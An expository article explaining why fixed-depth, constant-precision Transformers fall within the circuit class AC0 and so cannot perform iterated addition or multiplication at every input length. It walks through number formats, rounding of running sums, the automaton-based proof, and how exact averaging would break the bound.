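# Why constant-precision Transformers struggle with iterated addition and multiplication

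## Background: Transformers, number formats and circuits

Transformers are the neural networks behind almost all current language models. A Transformer cannot correctly add arbitrarily long lists of numbers or multiply arbitrarily long numbers if it has a fixed number of layers, stores every internal number in a fixed number of bits, and grows in width no faster than some power of the input length. This is because AC0 circuits, a weak kind of circuit, can simulate any such Transformer, but they cannot tell at every length whether at least half of a row of bits are 1s. A correct sum or product would answer that question, so AC0 circuits cannot compute those either.

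*How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proves the arithmetic result. The proof uses an earlier result from *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which showed that circuits can imitate constant-precision Transformers.

### One pass through a decoder

A decoder, the kind of Transformer used in chatbots, takes a sequence of $n$ tokens and outputs one more. Tokens are usually words or pieces of words; in arithmetic they are digits or short groups of digits. The decoder first replaces each token with its embedding, a vector of $d$ numbers, and adds a second vector that depends only on the token's position. The number $d$ is the width of the network.

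Then come $L$ layers, and $L$ is the depth. Every layer updates all $n$ vectors at once, in two stages. Attention moves information between positions. Three learned matrices turn the vector at position $i$ into a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The layer takes the inner product of $q_i$ with the key at every position up to $i$, converts these scores into positive weights that add up to 1 (the softmax function), and forms a weighted sum of the values:

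$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j)}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m)}, \qquad a_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j .$$

A fourth matrix maps $a_i$ back to width $d$. The feed-forward stage then processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple function such as $\max(0, x)$ to every coordinate, and multiplies by another matrix. Each stage adds its result to the vector it started from. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final position to score every token in the vocabulary, and outputs the token with the highest score. For an answer of several tokens, the model appends each new token to the row and runs again.

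Real models run several attention computations in parallel in each layer and rescale the vectors between stages, a step called layer normalisation. Li and colleagues omit the rescaling for simplicity and say that their analysis extends to it with more careful treatment. That care is necessary because, as Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) warn in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, normalisation can drastically change what a Transformer computes, depending on how one models it.

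For arithmetic with few bits, the long sums in this pass matter most, because their number of terms can grow with $n$ and no finite table can describe such a sum. The softmax denominator and the weighted sum of values each have one term per position, so up to $n$ terms. Every inner product and every row of a matrix multiplication adds about $d$ terms, and $d$ may also grow with $n$. The remaining operations each take one or two numbers and return one, so a finite table can describe any of them when the number of bits is fixed.

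### Number formats

*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) defines a fixed-point number as an integer $m$ times a constant $2^{-s}$, where $-2^{p-1} \le m < 2^{p-1}$, $p$ is the total number of bits and $s$ is the number of bits after the binary point. Setting $p = 4$ and $s = 0$ gives int4, the sixteen integers from −8 to 7. Deployed models usually combine an integer format with a scale factor and sometimes an offset, as *FP8 versus INT8 for efficient deep learning inference* (2023) explains. The scale factor changes the spacing between int4's values but not how many there are.

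A floating-point number divides its bits between a sign, an exponent $e$ and a mantissa $m$. With $M$ mantissa bits and a constant offset $B$, its value is normally

$$\pm \left(1 + \frac{m}{2^{M}}\right) \cdot 2^{\,e - B},$$

so the gaps between neighbouring numbers widen as the numbers get larger. Very close to zero the formats switch to even spacing, which lets them represent 0 exactly. The last column of the table gives the point up to which a format contains every whole number, before any scale factor.

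| Format | Sign + exponent + mantissa bits | Largest finite value | Contains every whole number up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | 1 + 8 + 23 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 16,777,216 |
| bfloat16 | 1 + 8 + 7 | about 3.39 × 10³⁸ | 256 |
| float16 | 1 + 5 + 10 | 65,504 | 2,048 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 1 + 5 + 2 | 57,344 | 8 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 1 + 4 + 3 | 448 | 16 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 1 + 2 + 1 | 6 | 4 |
| int4 | 4-bit integer | 7 | 7 |

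The bfloat16 format is the upper half of a float32 word (Vasilev, 2026, *Golden Ruler*), so it covers the same range as float32 with far coarser steps. *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues, 2022) proposes two 8-bit formats, E4M3 and E5M2, and recommends E4M3 for weights and activations and E5M2 for gradients. FP4 has only the magnitudes 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, so hardware groups FP4 numbers into blocks that share a scale. Each block holds 32 numbers in MXFP4 and 16 in Nvidia's NVFP4.

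When the exact result of an operation falls between two representable numbers, the machine rounds to the nearer one. Between 256 and 512, bfloat16 numbers are two apart, so 256 + 1 is halfway between 256 and 258, and the usual tie-breaking rule returns 256. Rounding can also turn small numbers into 0. The smallest positive E4M3 number is $2^{-9}$, so in a row of $n$ tokens, an attention weight of exactly $1/n$ rounds to 0 once $n$ reaches 1,024. More generally, Kolaitis and Sengupta state that a Transformer with a constant number of bits cannot spread its attention evenly over ever longer inputs.

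Papers and chips differ in how they handle overflow, which occurs when a result is beyond the largest finite value. Li and colleagues replace such a result with the largest finite value of the same sign, while *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) adds plus and minus infinity to the set of numbers. According to Vasilev, some chips convert the input 1000 to 448 in E4M3, others convert it to the error value "not a number", and the industry specification allows both.

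For sums of more than two numbers, we must also choose when to round. Li and colleagues round after every addition, as does recent theory such as *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026). Processors often behave differently. Micikevicius and colleagues expect operations on FP8 inputs to produce results in a wider format, with any conversion back to FP8 happening at the end.

### Constant and logarithmic precision

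A Transformer has constant precision if every number inside it takes at most $c$ bits, where $c$ does not depend on the input length. For example, an 8-bit number has at most 256 possible values however long the input is. Feng and colleagues use this setting to model int4, int8 and FP8, on the grounds that deployed models process thousands of tokens in the same number format. Their two impossibility theorems hold for both fixed-point and floating-point numbers.

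Logarithmic precision allows a number of bits proportional to $\log n$. Precision must grow at least this fast for one number to hold the index of any position or a count up to $n$. For $n = 100{,}000$, this takes 17 bits. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) introduced the assumption in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* as a realistic compromise between infinite precision, which makes a Transformer implausibly powerful, and severe restrictions on attention.

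Feng and colleagues go further and treat float32 as logarithmic precision, because 32 bits are plenty for practical inputs of around 100,000 tokens. Formally, though, float32 is a constant-precision format because it has 32 bits at every input length, and Merrill and Sabharwal say that practical Transformers use fixed precision. The two settings differ in how the number of bits grows with input length, and in existing hardware formats that number is fixed.

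### Circuits as a model of parallel computation

A Boolean circuit is a network of logic gates without loops. A NOT gate flips a bit, an AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 if any of them is. The size of a circuit is its number of gates (some authors count wires). Its depth is the largest number of gates that a signal passes through on its way to the output. For three bits $a$, $b$ and $c$, the circuit

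(a AND b) OR (a AND c) OR (b AND c)

decides whether at least two of them are 1. It has four gates and depth 2.

A circuit only handles inputs of one length, so covering all lengths requires a circuit family, which contains a circuit $C_n$ for every input length $n$. AC0 is the class of problems solved by circuit families whose depth is bounded by a constant and whose size is bounded by a polynomial in $n$, using NOT gates, and AND and OR gates that accept any number of inputs. TC0 also allows majority gates, which output 1 if at least half of their inputs are 1.

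The limit on size matters in this definition. The three-bit circuit extends to $n$ bits with one AND gate for every group of $n/2$ inputs and a single OR gate on top. The depth is still 2, but for 100 bits the circuit needs about $10^{29}$ gates. Furst, Saxe and Sipser proved in 1984 that no constant-depth, polynomial-size circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates can compute majority, or parity, which is whether the number of 1s is odd. AC0 is therefore strictly smaller than TC0.

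A circuit's depth measures its running time if all gates at the same level work simultaneously. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore read AC0 and TC0 as the problems that a machine with enough parallel processors can solve in constant time. A Transformer works the same way, using the same $L$ layers for ten tokens as for ten thousand, and its attention over all positions corresponds naturally to gates with unlimited inputs. Kolaitis and Sengupta contrast this with the Chomsky hierarchy, an older classification of languages by grammars and automata, which suits machines that process their input one symbol at a time.

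The definition of a circuit family does not require $C_{100}$ and $C_{101}$ to resemble each other, so a family can have the right answer for each length wired in, and some families solve problems that no algorithm can. This does not weaken an impossibility proof, because if a free choice of circuit at every length is not enough, a single network is not enough either. Li and colleagues also let the Transformer vary with the input length. Their theorem therefore still applies if an engineer builds a new network for every length of number, provided that the networks all have the same depth and precision and a polynomial width.

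### Reductions and their direction

A reduction from problem A to problem B is a simple procedure that turns any input of A into an input of B, so that the answer to B gives the answer to A. It shows that B is at least as hard as A, since anyone who can solve B can also solve A. The procedure must be simple because otherwise it could solve A itself. For questions about AC0, "simple" means that AC0 circuits can carry it out.

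Majority reduces to iterated addition, the task of adding many numbers. To find the majority of $n$ bits, we can insert plus signs between them and check whether the sum is at least $n/2$. For example, 1 + 0 + 1 + 1 + 0 is 3, which is at least half of 5, so the majority vote is yes. Inserting plus signs requires no computation, and AC0 circuits can compare the total with $n/2$. If AC0 circuits could also do iterated addition, they could compute majority. No AC0 circuits compute majority, so iterated addition is outside AC0.

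Showing what a constant-precision Transformer cannot do requires a reduction from majority to iterated addition, which makes addition at least as hard as majority. Feng and colleagues write of "reductions from Majority", but the shorthand "majority-reducible" suggests the opposite direction, rewriting addition as a majority vote, which would make addition the easier problem. Circuits with majority gates can add $n$ numbers of $n$ bits each, so iterated addition does lie in TC0, but this gives only an upper bound on its difficulty.

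### The three tasks

Feng and colleagues write whole numbers in a base $p \ge 2$ and let each token hold at most $c$ digits, much as current language models do. With $c = 3$, the number 13215 becomes the two tokens 13 and 215. Earlier theoretical work gave every whole number its own token. The size of the groups does not matter for the proofs, because a group of three decimal digits is one digit in base 1000, and the sum 44505 + 9416 = 53921 is valid in either base.

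There are three tasks:

- Integer addition takes two numbers of up to $n$ digits. The input `19+987=` calls for the answer 1006.
- Iterated addition takes $k$ numbers of up to $n$ digits, where $k$ may grow. The input `44055+18754+905=` calls for 63714.
- Integer multiplication takes two numbers of up to $n$ digits and asks for the lowest $l$ digits of the product. The input `382×3672=` calls for 1402704, or for 2704 if $l = 4$.

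The model writes the answer one token at a time, starting with the highest digits, without writing out intermediate steps. This order is awkward because a carry from the lowest digits can change the first token.

Feng and colleagues construct a constant-precision Transformer of constant depth, with width proportional to $n^2$, that adds any two $n$-digit numbers correctly. The obstacle appears only when adding long lists of numbers. Loose use of the word "addition" has caused some confusion about this. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists multi-digit addition among the things that Transformers of finite depth and finite precision cannot compute, which is mistaken for two numbers.

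### How the results came about

Work on these limits began by restricting attention. Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, studied, among other models, hard attention, in which each position copies the value from the single position with the highest score. The survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023) separates two findings that people often merge. Hahn showed that hard-attention models cannot recognise parity or correctly nested brackets, and Hao, Angluin and Frank (2022), in *Formal Language Recognition by Hard Attention Transformers*, showed that every language such models recognise is in AC0. Both results hold without a limit on the size or precision of the numbers.

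In *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits* (2021), Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith studied a softer form of attention, in which a position averages over all positions that tie for the highest score. They found that these models can compute functions outside AC0 but none outside TC0. Merrill and Sabharwal then proved the TC0 bound for any attention function, provided the numbers have logarithmic precision. In 2024, Li and colleagues kept the softmax but restricted the numbers to a constant number of bits, with rounding after every addition, which lowered the bound to AC0. They also proved that constant-precision Transformers of polynomial width can solve every problem in AC0, so the bound cannot be tighter. Feng and colleagues extended this work to arithmetic later that year, and their paper appeared in the *Findings* volume of the ACL conference in July 2025.

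## Turning a constant-precision Transformer into an AC0 circuit

Theorem 3.1 of Li and colleagues states that AC0 contains every problem a Transformer can solve in a single pass if it has a fixed number of layers, a constant number of bits per number and a width polynomial in the input length $n$. To prove it, we build a circuit for each $n$ that outputs the same token as the Transformer on every input of that length. The circuit may have polynomially many gates, but its depth must be the same for every $n$. Most operations in a Transformer are easy to convert, but a long sum with rounding after every addition is hard.

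### Single operations are lookup tables

Suppose every number takes 8 bits. Multiplying two of them is then a function from 16 bits to 8, so we can list all 65,536 possible inputs in a table with their rounded products. We can then build a circuit for each output bit from the rows in which that bit is 1. Each such row gets an AND gate that outputs 1 only on that row's 16 input bits, with NOT gates on the bits that are 0. One OR gate joins all the AND gates. The circuit for each output bit has three levels and fewer than 70,000 gates, regardless of how many tokens the Transformer processes.

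Adding or dividing two numbers, taking an exponential and applying $\max(0, x)$ work the same way, with the format's rounding and overflow rules built into each table. Choosing the highest-scoring token can also be done with a table, because the vocabulary has a fixed size.

Lookup tables become too large when the number of terms in a sum grows. A softmax denominator over 1,000 tokens depends on 8,000 bits, so its table would have $2^{8000}$ rows.

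### A long sum as a finite automaton

Li and colleagues define a sum as a chain of additions from left to right. Writing $r(x)$ for the representable number nearest to $x$, it is

$$r\big(\cdots r(r(x_1 + x_2) + x_3) \cdots + x_n\big).$$

Suppose a format represents only the integers from −3 to 3, and any result outside this range saturates, meaning that it becomes −3 or 3, whichever is closer. Li and colleagues' definition allows no smaller fixed-point format than the one with values from −1.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.5, and these integers are those values doubled. In this format, a sum can depend on how its terms are grouped. For example, (3 + 1) − 1 is 2, because 3 + 1 saturates at 3, while 3 + (1 − 1) is 3.

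However long the list, the running total is always one of seven numbers. The sum can therefore be computed by a finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states and a rule that gives the next state from the current state and input. The states are the seven possible totals, the inputs are the numbers in the list, and the rule takes state $x$ and input $y$ to $r(x + y)$. The table shows the next state from each of the seven states for some inputs.

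| Running total | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| after adding 1 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| after adding −1 | −3 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| after adding 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| after adding 2, then −1 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A circuit that simulated the automaton step by step would have a depth proportional to $n$. Each input acts as a function from states to states, so a circuit can instead compose neighbouring functions in pairs, then compose the results in pairs, and so on, which takes a depth proportional to $\log n$. This works for any finite automaton, but the constant depth of AC0 is not enough for all of them. Parity is outside AC0, even though its automaton has just two states, "even" and "odd", with the input 0 changing nothing and the input 1 swapping the states. The proof therefore has to use some property that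 rounded addition has and parity lacks.

### Rounding preserves order

The property is that no input reverses the order of two states. If $x \ge x'$, then $x + y \ge x' + y$, and rounding to the nearest representable number never reverses the order of two numbers. This is why no row in the table above decreases from left to right. Li and colleagues call an automaton "ordered" if its states can be ranked so that no input reverses their order. The parity automaton is not ordered, because the input 1 swaps its two states, which reverses their order whichever one we rank higher.

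The details of rounding hardly matter here, because any fixed rule for breaking ties preserves order. When a result lies exactly halfway between two representable numbers, Li and colleagues round toward zero and *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* rounds away from it. Saturation also preserves order, because the end of the range is the nearest representable number to everything beyond it.

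Now take any finite string of inputs $w$, and let $\pi_w(q)$ be the running total after adding all of $w$ to a starting total $q$. This function also preserves order, since each of its steps does. Suppose that $\pi_w(q) \ge q$. Applying $\pi_w$ to both sides gives $\pi_w(\pi_w(q)) \ge \pi_w(q)$, and repeating this gives

$$q \le \pi_w(q) \le \pi_w^2(q) \le \pi_w^3(q) \le \cdots$$

Only finitely many numbers are representable, so the totals must stop rising, and once two totals in a row are equal, all later ones are the same. If $\pi_w(q) \le q$, the totals fall until they stop changing. For example, let $w$ be "add 2, then add −1" in the toy format. Starting from −3, repeating $w$ gives −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 and then 2 forever. The totals settle after at most six repetitions in this format and at most 255 in any 8-bit format.

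An automaton is counter-free if no input string rearranges any set of its states. Ordered automata are counter-free because repeating a string that rearranged states would move some state around a cycle forever, and we have just seen that repeating any string eventually leads to a fixed state. The parity automaton is not counter-free, since the input 1 swaps its two states.

After enough repetitions of the same input, a counter-free automaton can no longer track the count. In the toy format, any list of three or more 1s adds up to 3. In bfloat16, a running total of 1s stops at 256, far below the format's largest value. Li and colleagues conclude that on long enough inputs a constant-precision Transformer cannot count, even modulo a fixed number. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) identifies the step from order to the absence of counters as the proof's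 key observation and reuses it for other models.

Li and colleagues leave infinities and error values out of their number format. Including them would not create a counter, because a running total that becomes "not a number" stays that way, and other totals still move in order, with the infinities at the two ends.

If overflow wrapped around, so that 3 + 1 gave −3, repeatedly adding 1 would cycle through the seven toy values, and the automaton would count modulo 7. London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, note that modular addition is outside AC0. Transformers with wrap-around arithmetic fall into ACC0, a larger class whose circuits also have gates that test whether the number of 1s is divisible by some constant. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) describes it as an open problem whether ACC0 circuits can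 take a majority vote, so an ACC0 bound alone would not rule out correct arithmetic. London and Kanade defend saturation as a reasonable model of quantized networks, which often clip extreme values.

### From counter-free automata to constant depth

The remaining step uses Krohn and Rhodes's 1965 theorem that any finite automaton can be built from a chain of simpler ones, each of which receives only the original input and the states of the automata before it. In each simple automaton, every input either permutes the states or resets them, sending all of them to the same state. Any permutations in the chain must come from permutations in the original automaton. A counter-free automaton has none, so every input to every automaton in its chain either resets the state or leaves it unchanged.

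In the toy format, we can split each number into three unit steps, so that 2 becomes +1, +1, 0 and −3 becomes −1, −1, −1. With saturation, adding these steps one at a time gives the same total as adding the number at once. We can represent the running total with a row of six switches, each either up or down, where the total is −3 plus the number of switches that are up.

A +1 sets the first switch to up. If that switch was already up, the +1 moves on to the second switch and does the same there; otherwise the step ends. A −1 sets switches to down in the same way, moving past those that are already down. A step that moves past all six switches changes nothing, as saturation requires, since the total was already at 3 or −3.

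For example, suppose the first three switches are up and the last three are down, so the total is 0. A +1 moves past the first three and raises the fourth, which makes the total 1. A −1 then lowers the first switch, and the total is 0 again.

Each switch is a reset automaton, because any step that reaches it determines its new position regardless of the old one. To find its position at some moment, we only need the most recent reset. The first switch is up after step $t$ if some earlier step was +1 and no −1 has come since:

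$$\bigvee_{i \le t} \Big( \text{step } i \text{ is } {+1} \;\wedge \bigwedge_{i < j \le t} \text{step } j \text{ is not } {-1} \Big).$$

(One more term covers a switch that starts in the up position and has not yet received a −1.) The formula is a level of AND gates feeding into an OR gate, and a circuit can evaluate it for every $t$ at once. Another level of gates determines which steps reach the second switch. A +1 reaches it if the first switch was up just before. The same formula then gives the position of the second switch at every moment, and the process repeats for each remaining switch. The whole sum takes about two dozen levels of gates, regardless of how many numbers are added.

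The circuit's depth depends on the number format. A format with seven values needs six switches, while int8, with 256 values, needs 255 switches and roughly a thousand levels of gates. That depth is still a constant. Li and colleagues point out that the depth of the circuits in their general proof also depends on the number of states.

The switches work because the toy values are evenly spaced. In a floating-point format, the same input can change a small total but leave a large one unchanged. The general theorem covers this case because it only requires the automaton to be counter-free. The final step turns a chain of reset automata into a circuit. For this, Li and colleagues cite a 1983 theorem by Chandra, Fortune and Lipton, which gives a constant-depth circuit with at most a constant times $n^3$ gates.

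Logic leads to the same conclusion. McNaughton and Papert showed in 1971 that counter-free automata recognise exactly the star-free languages, which are the sets of strings built from single symbols using concatenation, union, intersection and complement. First-order logic defines the same sets, using statements such as "there is a position $i$ with a +1 such that no later position has a −1". Each "there is" becomes an OR gate over all positions and each "for all" becomes an AND gate. According to *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (2025), if this logic can also use any facts about the positions themselves, such as whether $i$ is prime, it defines exactly the languages in AC0.

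### Stacking the layers

We can now replace a whole Transformer layer with gates. Tables handle the operations on one or two numbers, and summation circuits handle the rest. Many of the sums run side by side, but some have to wait for others. The longest sequence of dependent sums in one layer has seven stages:

1. the matrix products that give the queries, keys and values
2. the inner products of queries and keys
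3. the softmax denominators
4. the weighted sums of values
5. the matrix that maps the result back to width $d$
6. the first feed-forward matrix
7. the second feed-forward matrix

If a summation circuit has depth $D$, a layer has depth $7D$ plus a constant for the tables, and $L$ layers have $L$ times that depth. Neither $D$ nor $L$ depends on $n$, so the whole circuit has constant depth.

The number of gates stays polynomial too. A sum of $m$ terms takes up to about $m^3$ gates. A layer has roughly $6nd$ sums of $d$ terms in its matrix products, $n^2/2$ inner products of $d$ terms, and $nd + n$ sums of up to $n$ terms in attention. Up to a constant factor, this comes to

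$$nd^4 + n^2d^3 + dn^4$$

gates, which is polynomial in $n$ whenever $d$ is.

Li and colleagues omit this assembly because they consider it standard. London and Kanade carry it out for widths proportional to $\log n$, and *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* extends it to polynomial width. Kolaitis and Sengupta describe the general method, which is to build a small circuit for each part of a layer and then join the circuits. Hao and colleagues had already used this method for hard attention. The parallel attention computations in real models make the circuit larger but not deeper.

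Layer normalisation needs a more careful argument than the papers give. Li and colleagues argue that it leaves the upper bound intact because a computer can normalise a vector in polynomial time, but many problems with polynomial-time algorithms are outside AC0. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* treats normalisation as a lookup table, which works if the width is at most proportional to $\log n$. A wider vector has too many possible values for a table of polynomial size. However, its mean and variance are computed from sums over the coordinates, so the summation circuit can compute them too if the machine rounds after each addition.

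### Where the proof uses each assumption

The circuit has constant depth because the number of layers, $L$, is fixed. If $L$ grew with the input length, the same construction would give a circuit whose depth grew in proportion to $L$.

Polynomial width keeps the number of gates polynomial. The theorem would be false without this limit, because a feed-forward stage can simulate AND and OR gates, and a network of exponential width could therefore implement the exponential-size depth-2 circuit for majority.

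Constant precision matters mainly for the sums. With $c \log n$ bits per number, a table for multiplying two numbers would have $n^{2c}$ rows, which is still polynomial. But a running total could take about $n^c$ values, so the chain of reset automata would grow with the input. Li and colleagues therefore need a different method for logarithmic precision, which gives a bound of TC0 rather than AC0.

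The limit on bits has to apply to both the weights and the activations, which are the numbers a network computes as it runs. In many deployed models, only the weights are compressed. London and Kanade show that a Transformer with constant-precision weights can still compute every function in TC0 if its activations have logarithmic precision, it has enough extra positions for the computation, and its feed-forward stages can apply exact thresholds.

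The running total can take only a constant number of values because the machine rounds it at each step. This part of the proof doesn't apply if the machine keeps the total in a wider register and rounds at the end, as *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) permits for some sums. The proof also assumes that the machine adds the numbers in a chain. A machine could also add up separate groups and then combine the results in a tree, but Li and colleagues leave that case to future work.

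### A different network for every length

The circuit for length $n$ contains the Transformer's weights and position vectors as fixed constants, which may be unrelated from one length to the next, so the result is non-uniform. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) therefore writes the class as AC0/poly, where "/poly" means that the circuits may use a polynomial amount of extra information that depends only on the input length. The paper also extends the theorem to models that sample their next token from the predicted probabilities. An AC0 circuit can do this sampling if it receives random bits along with the input.

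Some dependence on $n$ is unavoidable at constant precision. With a fixed number of bits and a fixed width, there are only finitely many possible position vectors, so some positions in a long input must share one. The width must grow at least in proportion to $\log n$ to give each position its own vector. In practice this takes very little width, since three 8-bit coordinates can label more than 16 million positions. But a growing width still means a new network for each range of lengths. London and Kanade give the example of Meta's move from Llama 2 to Llama 3, which raised the context window from 4,096 to 128,000 tokens and doubled the width of the largest model.

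Letting the network and circuit vary arbitrarily with input length is unrealistic. If we number all computer programs, no algorithm can recognise the strings of $n$ ones for which program number $n$ eventually halts, but a family of one-gate circuits can. The circuit $C_n$ is an AND gate over all inputs if program $n$ halts, and otherwise always outputs 0. To exclude such cases, London and Kanade require that a single program generate the weights and position vectors for every $n$, using memory proportional to $\log n$. A program with the same memory limit can then generate the AC0 circuits too, so the upper bound still holds when both networks and circuits are restricted in this way.

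### The converse

Li and colleagues prove the converse in their Theorem 3.8, which states that Transformers with constant depth, constant precision and polynomial width can solve every problem in AC0. They prove it by building a Transformer that evaluates a given AC0 circuit.

The network first collects all input bits at the last position. The position vector for position $i$ has a 1 in coordinate $i$ and 0 elsewhere, which lets a feed-forward stage copy the bit $x_i$ into a coordinate reserved for position $i$. Attention then adds these vectors. Equal weights of $1/n$ would round to 0 on long inputs, so Li and colleagues make all the scores large enough to saturate the softmax's numerator and denominator. In the toy format, a score of 3 gives $\exp(3) \approx 20$, which saturates at 3. The denominator $3 + 3 + 3 + \cdots$ also saturates at 3, so every position gets a weight of $3/3 = 1$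 and the last position receives the complete input $(x_1, \ldots, x_n)$.

Feed-forward stages at the last position then evaluate the circuit, one level of gates at a time. For an OR gate, the network adds up the gate's inputs. The total may saturate, but it is positive exactly when at least one input is 1. The expression $\max(0, a) - \max(0, a - 1)$ then turns any positive integer $a$ into 1 and any other integer into 0.

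Saturation makes an AND gate harder to build. Adding the inputs, subtracting 1 for each of them, and checking whether the result is 0 can give the wrong answer. In the toy format, five 1s add up to 3, and subtracting 1 five times leaves −2, which wrongly suggests that some input was 0. Li and colleagues avoid this by alternating the additions and subtractions, as in $x_1 - 1 + x_2 - 1 + \cdots$. If every input is 1, the total returns to 0 after each pair. If any input is 0, the total is below 0 after that pair and every later one.

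The resulting Transformer has about as many layers as the circuit has levels, and its width is proportional to $n$ plus the number of gates. It uses only fixed-point numbers, and the upper bound also covers floating-point numbers, so a constant number of exponent bits adds no expressive power at polynomial width.

The converse fails when the width is only proportional to $\log n$. Circuits of some fixed polynomial size can then simulate the Transformer, and adding layers multiplies that size by a constant without raising the exponent. Li and colleagues show by a counting argument that, for every exponent $k$, AC0 contains problems that circuits of size $n^k$ cannot solve, so these narrow Transformers solve only part of AC0.

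Padding the input with blank tokens closes this gap, because the network can then spread the gates over many positions instead of packing them all into one wide vector. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* proves that the expressive power of padded Transformers at fixed depth depends only on whether precision is constant or grows with the input. The result assumes a polynomial number of blank tokens, networks that a program with logarithmic memory can generate, and a width times number of bits that grows at least in proportion to $\log n$, so that each position can have its own label. Under these conditions, the networks compute exactly AC0 with constant precision and exactly TC0 with logarithmic precision. Increasing the width up to any polynomial doesn't change either class, nor does replacing softmax with attention that averages over the highest-scoring positions.

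The paper uses fixed-point numbers and notes that its upper bounds may not carry over to floating point. This is not a concern at constant precision, because the order argument of Li and colleagues applies to both kinds of number. At logarithmic precision, however, Li and colleagues leave open whether TC0 circuits can simulate the Transformer when sums are rounded at every step and the numbers have exponent bits.

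## How the rounding of long sums decides the result

The circuit construction depends on rounding the running total after every addition. A number format specifies only how many bits each stored number has, so it doesn't determine whether a machine rounds this way. For example, a processor can add a thousand 8-bit numbers in an 8-bit register, in a 32-bit register or exactly, and store an 8-bit result in every case. With rounding after every addition, a constant-precision Transformer stays within AC0. If the machine instead computes the exact average and rounds once, a single attention head can compute a majority vote, and the argument that these Transformers struggle with iterated addition and multiplication no longer holds.

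### Where a running total stalls

Suppose a machine adds 1s one at a time in a floating-point format with $M$ mantissa bits. The format contains every whole number up to $2^{M+1}$, so the total is correct up to that point. Between $2^{M+1}$ and $2^{M+2}$, neighbouring numbers are 2 apart, so the next exact sum lies halfway between two of them:

$$2^{M+1} \;<\; 2^{M+1} + 1 \;<\; 2^{M+1} + 2 .$$

The usual tie-breaking rule, "ties to even", picks the neighbour whose last mantissa bit is 0. The mantissa of $2^{M+1}$ is all zeros and that of the next number ends in 1, so the sum rounds back to $2^{M+1}$. Adding more 1s therefore never changes the total.

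| Format | Mantissa bits | Total stalls at (ties to even) | Total stalls at (ties away from zero) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP4 (E2M1) | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 3 | 16 | 32 |
| bfloat16 | 7 | 256 | 512 |
| float16 | 10 | 2,048 | 4,096 |
| float32 | 23 | 16,777,216 | 33,554,432 |

Li and colleagues break ties toward zero, which makes the total stall at the same points as breaking ties to even. Breaking ties away from zero only postpones the stall. In bfloat16, the total then goes from 256 to 258 to 260, overcounting by one at each step, until it reaches 512. The gap between numbers there widens to 4, so adding 1 moves the total less than halfway to the next number. In FP4, the total stops at 6 because that is the largest number in the format.

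The stalling point scales with the number being added. In bfloat16, repeatedly adding 1/256 stalls at 1, which limits how high an attention head can count. For example, a head might give each of 1,000 tokens a score of 0, with the value 1 for a 1-bit and 0 for a 0-bit. The softmax denominator is then a sum of a thousand 1s and stalls at 256, so every weight is 1/256 instead of 1/1,000. The weighted sum adds 1/256 for each 1-bit and stalls at 1, so the head returns 1 whether 300 or 700 of the bits are 1s. If fewer than 256 bits are 1s, the exact count can still be recovered from the output, but this limit does not rise with the length of the input.

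These figures assume that the machine adds the terms one after another. If it instead adds 1,024 ones in pairs, then adds the results in pairs, and so on, the partial sums are 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 1,024, all of which bfloat16 represents exactly. This is the tree-shaped summation that Li and colleagues leave open.

### An exact average can take a majority vote

Now let the format contain only multiples of 1/2, and let the machine compute each average exactly before rounding it once to the nearest representable number. A head attends equally to five bits, with the value 1/2 for a 1 and 0 for a 0. With three 1s, and then with two, the averages are

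$$\frac{3 \times \tfrac12}{5} = 0.3 \;\to\; \tfrac12, \qquad\qquad \frac{2 \times \tfrac12}{5} = 0.2 \;\to\; 0 .$$

The head outputs the majority vote. For $k$ ones among $n$ bits, the average is $k/(2n)$, which is above the rounding threshold of 1/4 exactly when $k > n/2$.

If exactly half the bits are 1s, the average is 1/4 and the tie rounds to 0, although majority counts this case as a yes. A start token with the value 1/2 fixes this. The average becomes

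$$\frac{k+1}{2(n+1)},$$

which is above 1/4 exactly when $k \ge n/2$. If the machine always rounds down, the values 0 and 1 work without a start token, since $k/n$ then rounds to at least 1/2 exactly when at least half of the bits are 1s. Either way, one layer with a handful of representable numbers computes a function that no AC0 circuits compute, at every input length.

The extra power comes from the additional bits used to hold the sum. The exact sum of $n$ numbers with $c$ bits each can take about $c + \log_2 n$ bits, which is about 17 more than $c$ for 100,000 tokens. The sum therefore has logarithmic precision even though the stored numbers have constant precision.

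The attention weights must also stay unrounded until the end. In this format, a weight of 1/5 is closer to 0 than to 1/2. If the machine rounds the weights before it uses them, all five become 0 and the head returns 0 for every input.

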